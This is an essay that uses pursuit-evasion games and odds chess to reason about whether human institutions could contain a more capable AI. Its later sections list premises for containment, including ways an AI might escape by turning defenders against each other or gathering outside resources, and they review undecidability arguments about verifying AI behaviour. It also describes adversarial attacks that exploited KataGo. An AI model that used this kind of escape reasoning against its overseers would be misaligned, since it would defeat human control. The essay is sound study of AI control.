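The game takes place on an infinite chessboard. On each turn, an angel of power k can jump to any square that a chess king could reach in k moves (one square per move in any direction, including diagonally). The angel can fly over missing squares but can't land on them. On each of his turns, its opponent, the devil, permanently removes one square anywhere on the board. He wins if the angel has nowhere left to land, so to trap an angel of power 1,000 he has to surround it with a moat 1,000 squares wide. In *The Angel Problem*, Conway (1996) offered $100 for a proof that some angel can escape forever and $1,000 for a proof that the devil can trap every angel.

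The devil can never hurt his own position, because removing a square only restricts the angel. At worst, a move wastes a turn. Conway thought this was the main difficulty in proving that the angel wins.

An obvious strategy for the angel is to give each position a danger score, based on where the missing squares are, and always make the move with the lowest score. Conway explained how the devil can exploit this. If the score depends mostly on nearby squares, the devil builds an enormous horseshoe far to the north, open to the south. Even if the angel runs south in the meantime, the devil can then drive it north into the trap by repeatedly removing the square just south of it. If the score gives more weight to distant squares, the devil builds a smaller horseshoe and drives the angel into it by removing one square very far to the south. A friend of Conway's devised a score that accounted for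 horseshoes of every size, but Conway beat it by using a small horseshoe to drive the angel into a trap of a different shape.

### An angel that always moves north

Conway and Andreas Blass also studied an angel that must move north on every turn but can choose how far to go and how far to drift east or west. They called it a Fool and proved that the devil can catch a Fool of any power.

A Fool of power 2 climbs one or two rows per turn and drifts at most two columns. Suppose the devil picks a row H rows ahead. The Fool may take up to H turns to get there, drifting up to two columns left or right each turn, so it can reach about 4H squares of that row. The squares it can reach on the way form a cone that widens towards the north. The Fool needs at least H/4 turns to get halfway, and in that time the devil can remove H/4 squares of the chosen row, or one in every 16 of those within reach.

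From the halfway point, the Fool can reach only half as much of the row, or about 2H squares. It needs at least H/8 turns to halve the remaining distance, which gives the devil time to remove another one in 16 of the squares still within reach. Each time the distance halves, the reachable part of the row halves too, so the devil can again remove one more square in every 16. After 16 halvings, the devil has removed every square on that row that the Fool could still reach.

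Because a Fool of power 2 can jump over one missing row, the devil then does the same to the row just below. He must finish both rows before the Fool arrives, so he has to start far ahead. Conway's proof would put the wall about 17 billion rows from the Fool's starting point. For power 1,000, the devil needs a wall 1,000 rows thick, and its distance in rows has more than a billion digits. The proof depends on the infinite board and on the devil's freedom to build at any distance.

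The devil can still catch the Fool if it may also move sideways. He uses every second turn to remove squares from both ends of the row it is on, which eventually forces it north. If we look only at its moves north, it behaves like an ordinary Fool of much greater power, and the devil uses his other turns to catch that Fool. Conway showed that the devil can also catch an angel that promises never to retreat south by more than a fixed distance, or one that always moves further from its starting point.

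The devil can play against infinitely many such promises at once by using every second turn against the first, half of the remaining turns against the next, and so on. So for any point and any distance, he can force the angel either to move at least that much closer to the point at some stage or to be caught. To escape, the angel must be willing to turn back.

### The threshold at speed 2

Elwyn Berlekamp showed that the devil can catch an angel of power 1, which moves like a chess king, on any board of at least 32 by 33 squares. An angel of power 2 is faster and can also jump over a wall one square thick. To study speed alone, Kutz and Pór replaced the angel in *Angel, Devil, and King* with an α-King, which makes an average of α king's moves per removal and can't jump. At α = 1.5, for example, it takes three steps for every two squares the devil removes. They proved that the devil can catch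 any α-King with α below 2.

The method uses fences that the devil finishes only when he needs to. While the king runs past three squares of a fence at speed 1.5, the devil can remove two. So if one square in three is already missing, he can remove the others as the king gets to them. In general, against a king of speed α, he has to remove a fraction 1 − 1/α of the fence in advance, which is a third at speed 1.5 and almost half just below speed 2.

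In 2006, four mathematicians independently proved that the angel can win. Brian Bowditch proved it for power 4, and Gács (2007), in *The Angel Wins*, for some sufficiently large power. Máthé (2007), in *The Angel of power 2 wins*, and Kloster, in *A Solution to the Angel Problem*, proved it for power 2. Máthé and Kloster also showed that a king with two steps per turn can escape without jumping over a missing square. The threshold for speed is therefore exactly 2, since the devil can catch a king of any lower speed.

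On a three-dimensional board, the angel has more ways around any obstacle. Kutz (2004) proved in *The Angel Problem, Positional Games, and Digraph Roots* that a powerful enough angel can escape there.

### Keeping a hand on the wall

Máthé's angel treats the missing squares as the walls of a maze. It pretends that the whole western half of the board is missing, stands next to the edge facing north, and puts its left hand on the wall. On each turn it runs as far as it can without letting go. If the devil blocks its path, the angel follows the new wall around.

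The angel could lose if the wall led it back to its start, but a rough count shows that this can't happen to an angel of power 11. After 100 turns, the angel has touched at least 1,100 sides of missing squares. The devil has removed at most 100 squares, which have at most 400 sides in total, so at least 700 of the sides the angel touched belong to the original wall. The angel runs only north along that wall, so at some point it was at least 700 rows north of its start. It can run south only along the western sides of squares the devil removed, and there are at most 100 of those, so it is still at least 600 rows north of its start.

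For power 2, the count has to be exact. A connected group of n squares has at most 2n + 2 exposed sides, or about two per square in a long wall. An angel of power 2 can run past at least two sides per turn, so it gets round walls as fast as the devil can build them. When two missing squares touch only at a corner, the angel passes diagonally between them, so the walls it follows are always connected. Máthé's count shows that to lead this angel back to its starting row, the devil would need at least one more square than he has had time to remove.

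This argument requires a "nice" devil, who never removes a square that the angel has already used or could have jumped to earlier. Máthé proved that if any devil can catch the angel, a nice devil can at least confine it to a limited region. Whenever the angel takes a roundabout route, the nice devil imagines a short cut that reaches each square from the earliest place the angel could have jumped from. He then replies as the catching devil would to the short cut, but skips any removal that his own rule forbids. Since the wall-following angel escapes every limited region, no nice devil can confine it, and so no devil can catch an angel of power 2.

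Kloster gave the angel a direct strategy against any devil. The angel plans its route as a line along the edges of squares and advances two edges each turn, keeping the line on its left. At first the line runs straight north. After the devil removes a square, the angel can redraw the line ahead so that missing squares fall to the left of it. The angel accepts a detour only if it adds no more than two edges for each extra missing square it goes around. For example, a row of ten missing squares that juts out across the route adds ten edges out and ten back, which is exactly the limit.

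The budget makes the angel avoid traps before they close. Suppose the devil managed to close a loop of 100 edges around it. The angel would have taken at most 50 turns to run round the loop, so the devil would have removed at most 50 squares in that time. Now compare a line that goes past the entrance and leaves out the loop:

- It would have been 100 edges shorter.
- When the angel reached the entrance, at most 50 of the missing squares that this line gets round were not yet missing. At two edges per square, this counts against the line by at most 100 edges.

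So going past the entrance was already at least as good as going in. Kloster showed that an exact tie can trap the angel only in a loop it can leave on the same turn.

The devil can still make the angel travel a long way in directions it didn't choose. If the angel's route is clear for 1,000 rows, the devil has 500 moves to build a wall 500 squares long across it. While the angel runs along this wall, he builds a shorter one at the far end, then an even shorter one after that. By starting far enough ahead, he can force the angel round a spiral with as many turns as he likes, but eventually the walls become too short and the angel gets out.

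### Seeing the angel late

The devil in these games sees every jump as it happens. Bernstein, Crone and colleagues (2021), in *Sneaky Angel and Devil Game*, studied a devil who learns each of the angel's positions s turns late. They proved that he can still catch an angel of power 1, however long the fixed delay.

The devil makes up for the delay by building further away. Suppose the angel is heading for a row n squares ahead. During the first half of its journey, the devil removes every second square of that row, keeping the gaps centred on the column where he last saw the angel. During the second half, he removes the squares in between, starting with those closest to its last known column. By the time he has seen it three quarters of the way there, the wall is solid for about n/4 − 2 squares on either side of that column. The angel can have moved at most s columns since then, so the wall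 is wide enough if

n/4 − 2 ≥ s

A delay of ten turns therefore requires a row 48 squares ahead, and a delay of 100 turns requires one 408 squares ahead.

To stop an angel that can move in any direction, the devil first builds the corners of a large square around it, which takes 388 removals for a delay of ten turns. The corners form the side walls of four bays, one in each direction. When the angel enters a bay, the devil builds the wall at its far end, and when the angel is in the middle, the devil removes squares there. The distance from the starting point to the far walls grows roughly in proportion to the delay, from 480 squares for a delay of ten turns to 4,080 for a delay of 100.

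If the devil never learns the angel's position, building a barrier far from the angel is no longer enough. He has to block every route it could have taken, treating it like the gas that represents an unseen robber. Results on spreading fires show that removing even three squares per turn would not confine an unseen angel of power 1.

### An evader that spreads

In the firefighter problem, which Bert Hartnell introduced in 1995, a fire starts at one or more nodes of a graph. On each turn, firefighters permanently protect some nodes that aren't burning, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbour. The firefighters contain it if it can no longer spread.

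Wang and Moeller proved that on an infinite square grid, where each node has four neighbours, protecting one node per turn is not enough to contain a fire that starts at a single node. They also showed that protecting two per turn can contain it within eight turns, after 18 nodes have burned. Ng and Raff showed that any repeating schedule that averages more than 3/2 nodes per turn contains any fire that starts at a finite number of nodes. Feldheim and Hod (2010) proved in *3/2 firefighters are not enough* that this threshold is exact. The schedule 2, 1, 2, 1, ..., which averages 3/2, fails even against a fire that starts at one node.

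Left alone, the fire grows as a diamond whose four diagonal fronts each advance one step per turn. Feldheim and Hod count the endangered nodes on these fronts, meaning the unprotected nodes next to the fire. When a front advances, it gains at least one endangered node, because a group of m burning nodes on one diagonal has at least m + 1 neighbours on the next. Each new firefighter removes at most one node from the count, and a front stops only when its count is zero.

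Under the schedule 2, 1, 2, 1, the number of endangered nodes always stays above half the combined length of the four fronts. If two neighbouring fronts had stopped, all these nodes would have to be on the other two, which are too short to hold them because they make up only half the combined length. A similar argument shows that two opposite fronts can't both have stopped. At least three fronts therefore advance on every turn, and the fire grows for ever.

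If the fire can also spread diagonally, like a chess king, the threshold is three protected squares per turn. With slightly more than three, Feldheim and Hod's firefighters build a long wall to the north, then walls to the east, west and south, always keeping the ends of the unfinished barrier just ahead of the fire. The smaller the margin above three, the longer this takes. For a fire that starts on a block of three by three squares, their strategy gives these results:

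| Protected squares per turn, on average | Turns to contain the fire, at most | Final size of the fire, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1,500 | 762 by 1,502 |
| 3.01 | 123,000 | 61,602 by 123,002 |

Reducing the margin to a tenth therefore multiplies the time by about 80 and the burned area by more than 6,000.

The devil has to remove squares six times as fast to stop a fire as to catch a single king that he can see. He can catch the king if he removes more than half a square for each step it takes, but stopping the fire requires more than three. Kutz and Pór's devil can leave gaps in a fence until the king comes near. A fire spreads in all directions at once, so the barrier has to be ready wherever the fire reaches it.

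Firefighters on the square grid do not always need the freedom to build anywhere. *Firefighting with a Distance-Based Restriction* (2022) limits how far each firefighter can travel between turns. If the limit is three steps or more, two firefighters can still contain the fire by building a barrier that spirals around it. If the limit is one step, it takes four, who surround the fire before it can spread.

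A third dimension makes fires much harder to contain. Develin proved in *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher* that it takes five firefighters per turn to contain a fire that starts at one node of a three-dimensional grid. Each node has only six neighbours, so they have to surround the fire almost immediately. For any fixed number of firefighters per turn, there is some larger outbreak they cannot contain, so a late start can make containment impossible. On a flat grid, two firefighters per turn can contain any finite fire, even if they start late, though more of the grid burns.

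The defenders do far better if protection also spreads. Enright, Huggan and colleagues (2026), in *The Infectious Vaccination Problem*, took the idea from research on rabies vaccines that could spread between bats. In their version, each vaccinated node vaccinates its neighbours on the next turn, unless the infection has already reached them. One new vaccination per turn is then enough to contain an outbreak that starts at a single node on a grid of any dimension. This takes four vaccinations and at most five turns in two dimensions, and six vaccinations and at most ten turns in three. But on a tree, spreading protection saves no more nodes than ordinary protection does, because protecting a node already cuts off everything beyond it.

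### Walling in a fire on open ground

Alberto Bressan introduced a continuous version of the problem in 2007. A fire starts as a disc in the plane and spreads in every direction at speed 1. The defender can build walls anywhere, at a total speed of λ, and the fire has to go round them. Bressan proved that the defender can contain the fire if λ is above 2 and can't if λ is 1 or less. He conjectured that any speed of 2 or less is too slow. In 2011 he offered $500 for an answer, as Klein notes in *Geometric firefighting*.

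Schmidt (2026), in *A Lower Bound on The Blob*, describes a strategy that works at any speed above 2. The defender starts at one point on the edge of the fire and builds two walls from there, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, each at speed λ/2. Each wall has to move outwards at speed 1 to keep up with the fire, and the rest of its speed carries it round the edge. The walls form two spirals that meet on the far side, where the distance from the centre of the fire is

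(starting radius) × exp(π / √(λ²/4 − 1))

At λ = 3, this is about 17 times the starting radius. At λ = 2.5 it is 66 times, at 2.1 about 18,000 times, and at 2.01 about 42 trillion times.

Building the barrier from both ends is important because a defender who builds only a single spiral around the fire needs a speed above 2.614, as Bianchini and Zizza (2025) proved in *Existence of spiral strategies for blocking fire spreading*.

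For almost two decades, nobody could rule out any speed between 1 and 2. In September 2026, Schmidt proved that 1.5 is too slow. The next month, Bressan and Talamini (2026) raised this bound to about 1.626 in *On the Minimum Speed for a Fire Blocking Problem*.

They start from the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary for its area. If the burned area is A, its boundary is at least 2√(πA) long. By time t, the defender has built at most λt of wall, so the fire can spread along the rest of the boundary, and

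rate at which the burned area grows ≥ 2√(πA) − λt

If λ is at most π/2 (about 1.571), this inequality means the burned area is always at least as large as a disc whose radius grows at half the fire's normal speed, so the defender can't contain the fire.

Bressan and Talamini improve on π/2 by comparing the fire at two times. The walls can't move, so if they cover as much of the boundary as possible at the earlier time, they can't all be in the best place later, when the fire is larger. Bressan and Talamini turn this into the bound of 1.626 by comparing the two burned regions with a pair of joined soap bubbles, an idea that GPT-6 Astra suggested.

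Bressan and Talamini also proved that the conjecture is correct if the whole barrier is a single closed loop. The fire starts inside the loop and can reach any point on it by a path shorter than half the loop's length. So if the loop is 100 units long, the fire reaches every part of it in less than 50 units of time. The defender has to finish all 100 units by then, which takes a speed above 2.

If a speed of 2 or less can work at all, the defender must therefore also build walls that only delay the fire and end up surrounded by it. Schmidt calls these walls gambits, because the defender sacrifices them to gain time. Gambits help in an easier problem, where the defender only has to stop the fire from crossing an infinite straight line. *Geometric Firefighting in the Half-plane* (2019) shows that, when the fire spreads as a diamond, this takes a speed of at least 2 without gambits, but 1.8772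 is enough with them. It is not known whether gambits can also lower the speed needed to enclose a fire to 2 or less.

A single runner is much easier to wall in than a fire. Máthé points out that Kutz and Pór's method also works in the open plane, where a devil who draws one unit of wall per turn can trap a runner who covers less than two. The devil therefore needs to build at only a little more than half the runner's speed. To enclose a fire, he must build at more than 1.626 times the fire's speed, which is over three times the ratio needed for a runner.

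## Skill: finding and following a winning strategy

A winning strategy helps only a side that can find and follow it, and finding it can be far harder than following it.

### Finding the strategy

If there are only a few cops, a computer can find their strategy by working backwards from capture. A position records where everyone stands and whose turn it is. The computer first marks every position in which a cop is on the robber's node. It then marks each position from which the cops can move to a marked one, and each position from which the robber can't avoid moving to a marked one. It repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. The cops can win if they can choose starting nodes that give a marked position wherever the robber starts. They do so by always moving to a position that the computer marked earlier than the current one.

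Kinnersley notes in *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete* that there are at most n^(k+1) ways to place k cops and a robber on n nodes. For any fixed number of cops, the work of finding a winning strategy therefore grows only as a fixed power of n. On a network of 1,000 nodes, there are a million possible placements with one cop and a billion with two. With ten cops, there are about 3 × 10²⁶, even if we treat the cops as interchangeable.

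Kinnersley proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth if the number of cops isn't fixed in advance. He showed how to turn any problem solvable in exponential time into a question about whether k cops are enough on some graph. Some of those problems provably take exponential time, so deciding whether k cops are enough must also take exponential time in the worst case.

His proof builds networks that force the cops and the robber to simulate a computation. One part of each network makes the cops travel one at a time. It contains k linked refuges, numbered 1 to k, and a cop can guard a refuge only from a post with the same number. A cop travelling between posts can guard only refuge 1, so if two cops travel at once, some refuge is unguarded. The robber can run there and stay among the refuges until the cops guard all of them again.

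The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds for defenders with less computing power than their opponent. They can plan before the game starts, and a faster computer doesn't help the other side much. On the network of 1,000 nodes, a computer a thousand times faster can analyse teams only one or two cops larger by working backwards. The theorem also concerns the exact number of cops needed on the most difficult networks, which defenders with cops to spare may not need to know. Two cops can catch an equally fast robber on a 100 by 100 grid if they know the right strategy, but 100 cops can line up along one edge and march across.

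The robber can also have a winning strategy that he can't find. On some infinite trees, he could escape by running along an endless path, but no computer program can find one, so a cop there can catch any robber controlled by a program just by walking towards him.

### A script for one cop

Quilliot, and independently Nowakowski and Winkler, found a quick way to tell whether one cop is enough. A node covers one of its neighbours if it is also linked to all of that neighbour's other neighbours. The test is to remove any covered node, then repeat on the remaining graph until it has no covered nodes. One cop can win exactly when this leaves a single node. The sequence of removals, called a dismantling order, gives the cop her strategy.

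Suppose six towns, numbered 1 to 6, lie on a ring road, with two linked hubs, West and East, in the middle. West also has links to towns 6, 1, 2 and 3, and East to towns 3, 4, 5 and 6. A cop who only chases the robber round the ring road will never catch him. The network does have a dismantling order, however:

| Node removed | Neighbours it still has | Node that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, West | West |
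| 2 | 3, West | West |
| 4 | 3, 5, East | East |
| 5 | 6, East | East |
| 3 | West, East | West |
| 6 | West, East | West |
| West | East | East |

The cop uses this table from the bottom up, following the robber's shadow as she does on a guarded path. When the robber stands on a node that is missing from the graph, his shadow is on the node that covers it. If that node is missing too, his shadow is on the node that covers that one, and so on. When only East is left, his shadow is always on East, so she starts there.

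On each turn, she puts back the node that was removed last and steps onto the shadow's new position. She can always reach it, because before the robber moved she was either on the shadow in the enlarged graph or on the node that covers it, which is linked to everywhere the shadow could go next. After at most seven turns, every node is back and the shadow is in the same place as the robber, so she has caught him.

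Suppose he starts in town 1. When the cop puts West back, his shadow is there, so she moves to West. He can stay in town 1 or move to town 2 or 6, but all three are next to her, so she catches him on her next move. She can follow the table without understanding why it works, and he can't escape, however skilled he is.

### Simple agents and a fast intruder

In 2002 Barrière, Flocchini, Fraigniaud and Santoro studied how a team of simple programs, called agents, could catch an intruder in a computer network. A later survey by two of them, *Distributed Security Algorithms for Mobile Agents*, describes an intruder that can be arbitrarily fast and may know where every agent is. The agents can be arbitrarily slow, and they notice the intruder only when they run into it. They start together on one machine and can move only along links between machines.

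An agent clears a link by crossing it. The link stays clear if another agent remains at the end it came from, or if all the other links there are already clear. On a tree, the agents can work out how many of them they need by starting from the machines at the ends of the branches, which count as 1. Where several branches meet, let a be the largest number needed for any branch ahead and b the second largest. The number needed from that machine onwards is

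max(a, b + 1)

As with blind flying cops, one agent guards the point where the branches meet while the others clear the branches. They leave the branch that needs the most agents for last, when the guard is free to help, so the team needs an extra agent only if two branches tie for the most agents needed.

The number of agents a team needs can depend on where it starts. Take a tree of seven machines, with one at the top, two below it, and two more below each of those. A team starting at the top needs three agents, because each branch takes two to clear and one must guard the top while they clear the first. A team starting at either middle machine needs only two. One stays there while the other clears the two machines below and returns. Both then go up through the top machine and down to the other middle machine, where they do the same.

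The machines can do this calculation themselves, without a central planner. Each machine at the end of a branch sends its neighbour the number 1. Every other machine waits until all but one of its neighbours have sent it a number, then applies the rule and sends the result to the remaining neighbour. In *Connected Graph Searching*, Barrière, Flocchini and colleagues prove that the best strategy for a tree can be found in time proportional to the tree's size. When the agents enter a branch, they send in the number of agents calculated for it.

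Mitsou's *Capture of an Intruder by Mobile Agents* reports that a tree of n machines never needs more than log₂ n agents, rounded down. So 19 slow, blind agents are enough for any tree of a million machines, and some trees of that size need at least 18. The number is this high partly because the agents must walk between machines and keep the cleared area in one piece. Barrière and colleagues proved that this requirement less than doubles the number of agents needed on any tree. They conjecture that on other networks it multiplies the number by at most a little over two, but the bound they proved on that factor grows with log n.

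Even with simple rules, agents need large teams to clear networks with many routes. On a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges are joined, they need a team of 201. On the hypercube, a highly connected network once popular for parallel computers, a simpler rule can require more agents. With a coordinator, a team proportional to n/√(log n) can clear n machines. If each agent instead decides for itself by checking whether neighbouring machines are clean, the strategy in *Distributed Security Algorithms for Mobile Agents* uses n/2 agents. For about a million machines, it needs roughly 524,000 agents, but they finish in 20 steps because they can all work at once.

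### Extra pieces against a stronger player

The cop and the software agents have scripts that cover everything their opponents could do. Chess players have no such script, so a stronger opponent can win by giving them difficult decisions. The stronger player can make the game more even by giving "odds", which means starting without some pieces. The rules stay the same, so we can measure how much skill a given advantage offsets.

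Chess ratings put skill on a common scale. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for each point the other scores. Strong club players are often rated around 2,000, and a player normally has to reach 2,500 at some point to become a grandmaster.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested several handicaps against Stockfish 14, a chess engine rated about 3,550. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal would be expected to win roughly one even game in a million. The results were very different once Stockfish gave up some pieces:

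- Without its queen, Stockfish won only one of ten games.
- Without its two bishops, it won two of four.
- Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal's first win took about 30 more.
- Without a knight, it won every game.

titotal's plan was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, so the advantage grows from 30 to 50 per cent. The remaining position is also simpler, with fewer ways for the engine to set traps.

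The two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook on this scale, but they made far more difference. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had often won back most of the material. An advantage does little to help the weaker player if they can't use it before the stronger player reduces it.

### An engine trained to play from behind

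Stockfish is not designed for these games. Like other ordinary engines, it looks for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favor the positions a human would find hardest. As one commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out, engines designed to play strong but fallible opponents do much better.

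Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches in which the project's chess engine played without a knight. In March 2024 David Navara, an elite grandmaster, beat a version that used an ordinary neural network. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, faced a version with a network trained to play with this kind of handicap. In the games where each human had three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one, while Liang won none, drew four and lost six.

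Playing well from a lost position is partly a different skill from playing well against an equal. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that an odds engine, which starts at a disadvantage, improves only up to a point as it examines more positions with a standard search method. Beyond that, it begins to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. A search method designed to avoid this raised the Leela bots' ratings against humans by about 150 points.

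Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela bots, and others have published scores from many of the bots' games. The table draws on Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, on *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), and on Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Human side | Result for the human side |
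|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 2 wins, 5 draws, 1 loss |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | 1 win, 2 draws, 13 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 17 players in Jerusalem | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 9 wins, 11 draws, 39 losses |
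| Queen, with the human giving up a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 on points |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated above 3,000 on Lichess at this speed | 58 wins, 50 draws, 338 losses |

Nakamura scored better than most players when Leela played without a knight. Other players in the world top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, and Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to the knight-odds bot by 8.5 to 0.5. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura still lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela played without a rook instead of a knight.

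The queen-for-knight result came from an open challenge with a $300 prize. Grandmasters and other titled players played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move, and only Xiong came out ahead, despite a losing record on his first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, and many players failed to win endgames in which they were a piece up. Xiong credited his success to practice in very fast games against the queen-odds bot.

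The Jerusalem games show that even a large advantage can leave little room for error. Lichess, the website that hosted them, gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with an engine's. No human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. The players who won usually found a way to simplify the position.

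Navara had prepared for his match with five rules that served the same purpose: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and manage his time. These rules fall far short of a winning strategy because they don't specify his next move, but following them steers the game towards positions where finding a good move takes less skill.

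### What a piece is worth

Scores like these show roughly how much skill extra pieces can offset. For games with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even when the engine starts without a rook, and about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. The knight estimate is less certain because the Jerusalem event included only two games at those odds.

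The rate depends heavily on how long the humans have to think. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in the fast games against top grandmasters, but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference of almost 600 points comes mainly from the humans' extra time. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups of players were very different and the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably underrated.

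The rating gap that an extra piece can offset also depends on how good the weaker player is. In a comment quoted by titotal, Kaufman estimates that a player rated 2,400 can start without a knight against one rated 1,800 and have an even game, which is a gap of 600 points. For a player rated 1,400, the gap is only about 300 points, so the opponent would be rated about 1,100. Weaker players are more likely to lose the extra piece through a blunder. As a child, titotal used to lose even with an extra queen, against a father who played in local tournaments.

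These figures make titotal's success against Stockfish look surprising. If a knight offsets only 300 rating points for a player rated 1,100, two bishops shouldn't offset more than 2,400. The most likely explanation is that Stockfish plays badly when it is behind in material, compared with engines built to play from behind. The experiment therefore measured how well one engine plays in unfamiliar conditions more than it measured the limits of what skill can do.

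Those limits have changed quickly. When the queen-odds bot was new, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength at about 1,800 on the site's scale for games of moderate length. By December 2025, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with it in fast games. Better training and search had made the same handicap worth much less to the human.

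An exchange rate is also an average over games, so it can't provide the guarantee that a winning strategy does. titotal beat Stockfish easily with an extra queen but still lost one game in ten. The rate holds only for chess, where both players see the whole board and neither can change the rules. titotal notes that we can infer very little from the experiment about how large an advantage would be needed elsewhere.

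### Crowds against a champion

Weaker players can also try to make up for a lack of skill with numbers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a single game against more than 50,000 people on a Microsoft website. Each side had a day per move, and the crowd played whichever move got the most votes. Four young experts published recommendations, and many participants analysed the game together on a public message board. On move 10, the crowd adopted a new idea from one of the experts, Irina Krush. Kasparov later said he had lost control of the game at that point, but he won after 62 moves.

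In 2025 Magnus Carlsen played more than 143,000 people on Chess.com, also with a day per move and the crowd voting on each of its moves. The game used a shuffled starting position, which made memorised openings much less useful. It ended in a draw after 32 moves, when the crowd forced a repetition.

The larger crowd got the better result, but two games are too few to show that its size was the reason, and the opponents, starting positions and available analysis also differed. However many people vote, they choose only one move, so their skill doesn't add up. The quality of the move depends on whether the best analysis reaches enough voters in time. In the Kasparov game, Krush's recommendation for one move near the end came too late to guide the vote.

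### A hidden weakness

A weaker player can sometimes win without extra pieces or allies by finding positions that the stronger player handles badly. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions in which Leela Chess Zero has trouble finding the winning move because that move depends on parity (whether some quantity is odd or even).

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a much more damaging weakness in programs that play Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. They trained a program to exploit KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which situations made KataGo blunder. It then won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a strong Go player in general.

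The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Finding this weakness took a great deal of computation, but a person can learn to exploit it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without help from a computer during play.

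The weakness proved difficult to repair. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, which helped against the original attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair by training a new attacker, which won 91 per cent of its games against the repaired program. They then trained a Go program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, but another new attacker beat it in 81 per cent of games. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

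## The argument from these games to AI, premise by premise

A chess engine that gives up its queen is far more skilled than its opponents, but it still has to follow the rules of chess. Applying the games to AI means showing that something would constrain an AI as firmly. The argument that human institutions could contain an AI more capable than the people in them has six premises:

1. In some games, the layout, numbers or rules let weaker defenders contain a stronger evader.
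2. An AI's superiority is of a kind that those games cover, such as speed, reach or skill at choosing moves.
3. The defenders know every route the AI could take.
4. Their barriers hold, and capture is final.
5. The defenders act as one, and the AI can't turn any of them against the others.
6. Containment begins before the AI has gained resources outside.

If all six premises are true and the defenders follow a winning strategy, they are sure to succeed. If one is false, success is no longer guaranteed, though they may still succeed, as a lone cop does against a robber who moves at random.

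The theorems prove the first premise. On any tree, for example, one walking cop can catch a robber of unlimited speed. But the premise concerns only some games. In the open plane, no number of slightly slower lions can be sure of touching a man. The other five premises have to show that containing an AI is more like the game on the tree than the game in the open plane. One published argument concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligence at all, which would make those five premises irrelevant.

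### Containment and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, treat a superintelligence as a program that takes in a description of the world and then acts on the world. They define containment as letting the program act if and only if it would not harm humans, so whoever contains it must work out in advance whether it would do harm.

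Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no general procedure can always predict whether a program will do harm. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T eventually stops, so a procedure that could always predict harm could also tell whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can be sure of containing it. At best, they write, the chance of a mistake can be very small but never zero.

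*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct version. Suppose a verifier reads a program's code and reports whether the program will always behave acceptably. An adversarial program could include a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code and do the opposite of what it predicts, so the verifier would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

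The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to procedures that must work for every possible program, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers can choose which program to build, write it so that its behaviour is easier to check, and prevent it from running arbitrary subroutines. Kinnersley's theorem about cops is limited in a similar way, since defenders who design the network can avoid the ones on which a winning strategy is hardest to find. CSER also warns that a real AI may be too complex to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting it.

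The argument also depends on the words "if and only if". Let H be the set of harmless actions and A the set of actions that a barrier allows. Alfonseca and colleagues require the two sets to be identical:

A = H

Safety requires only that every allowed action is harmless:

A ⊆ H

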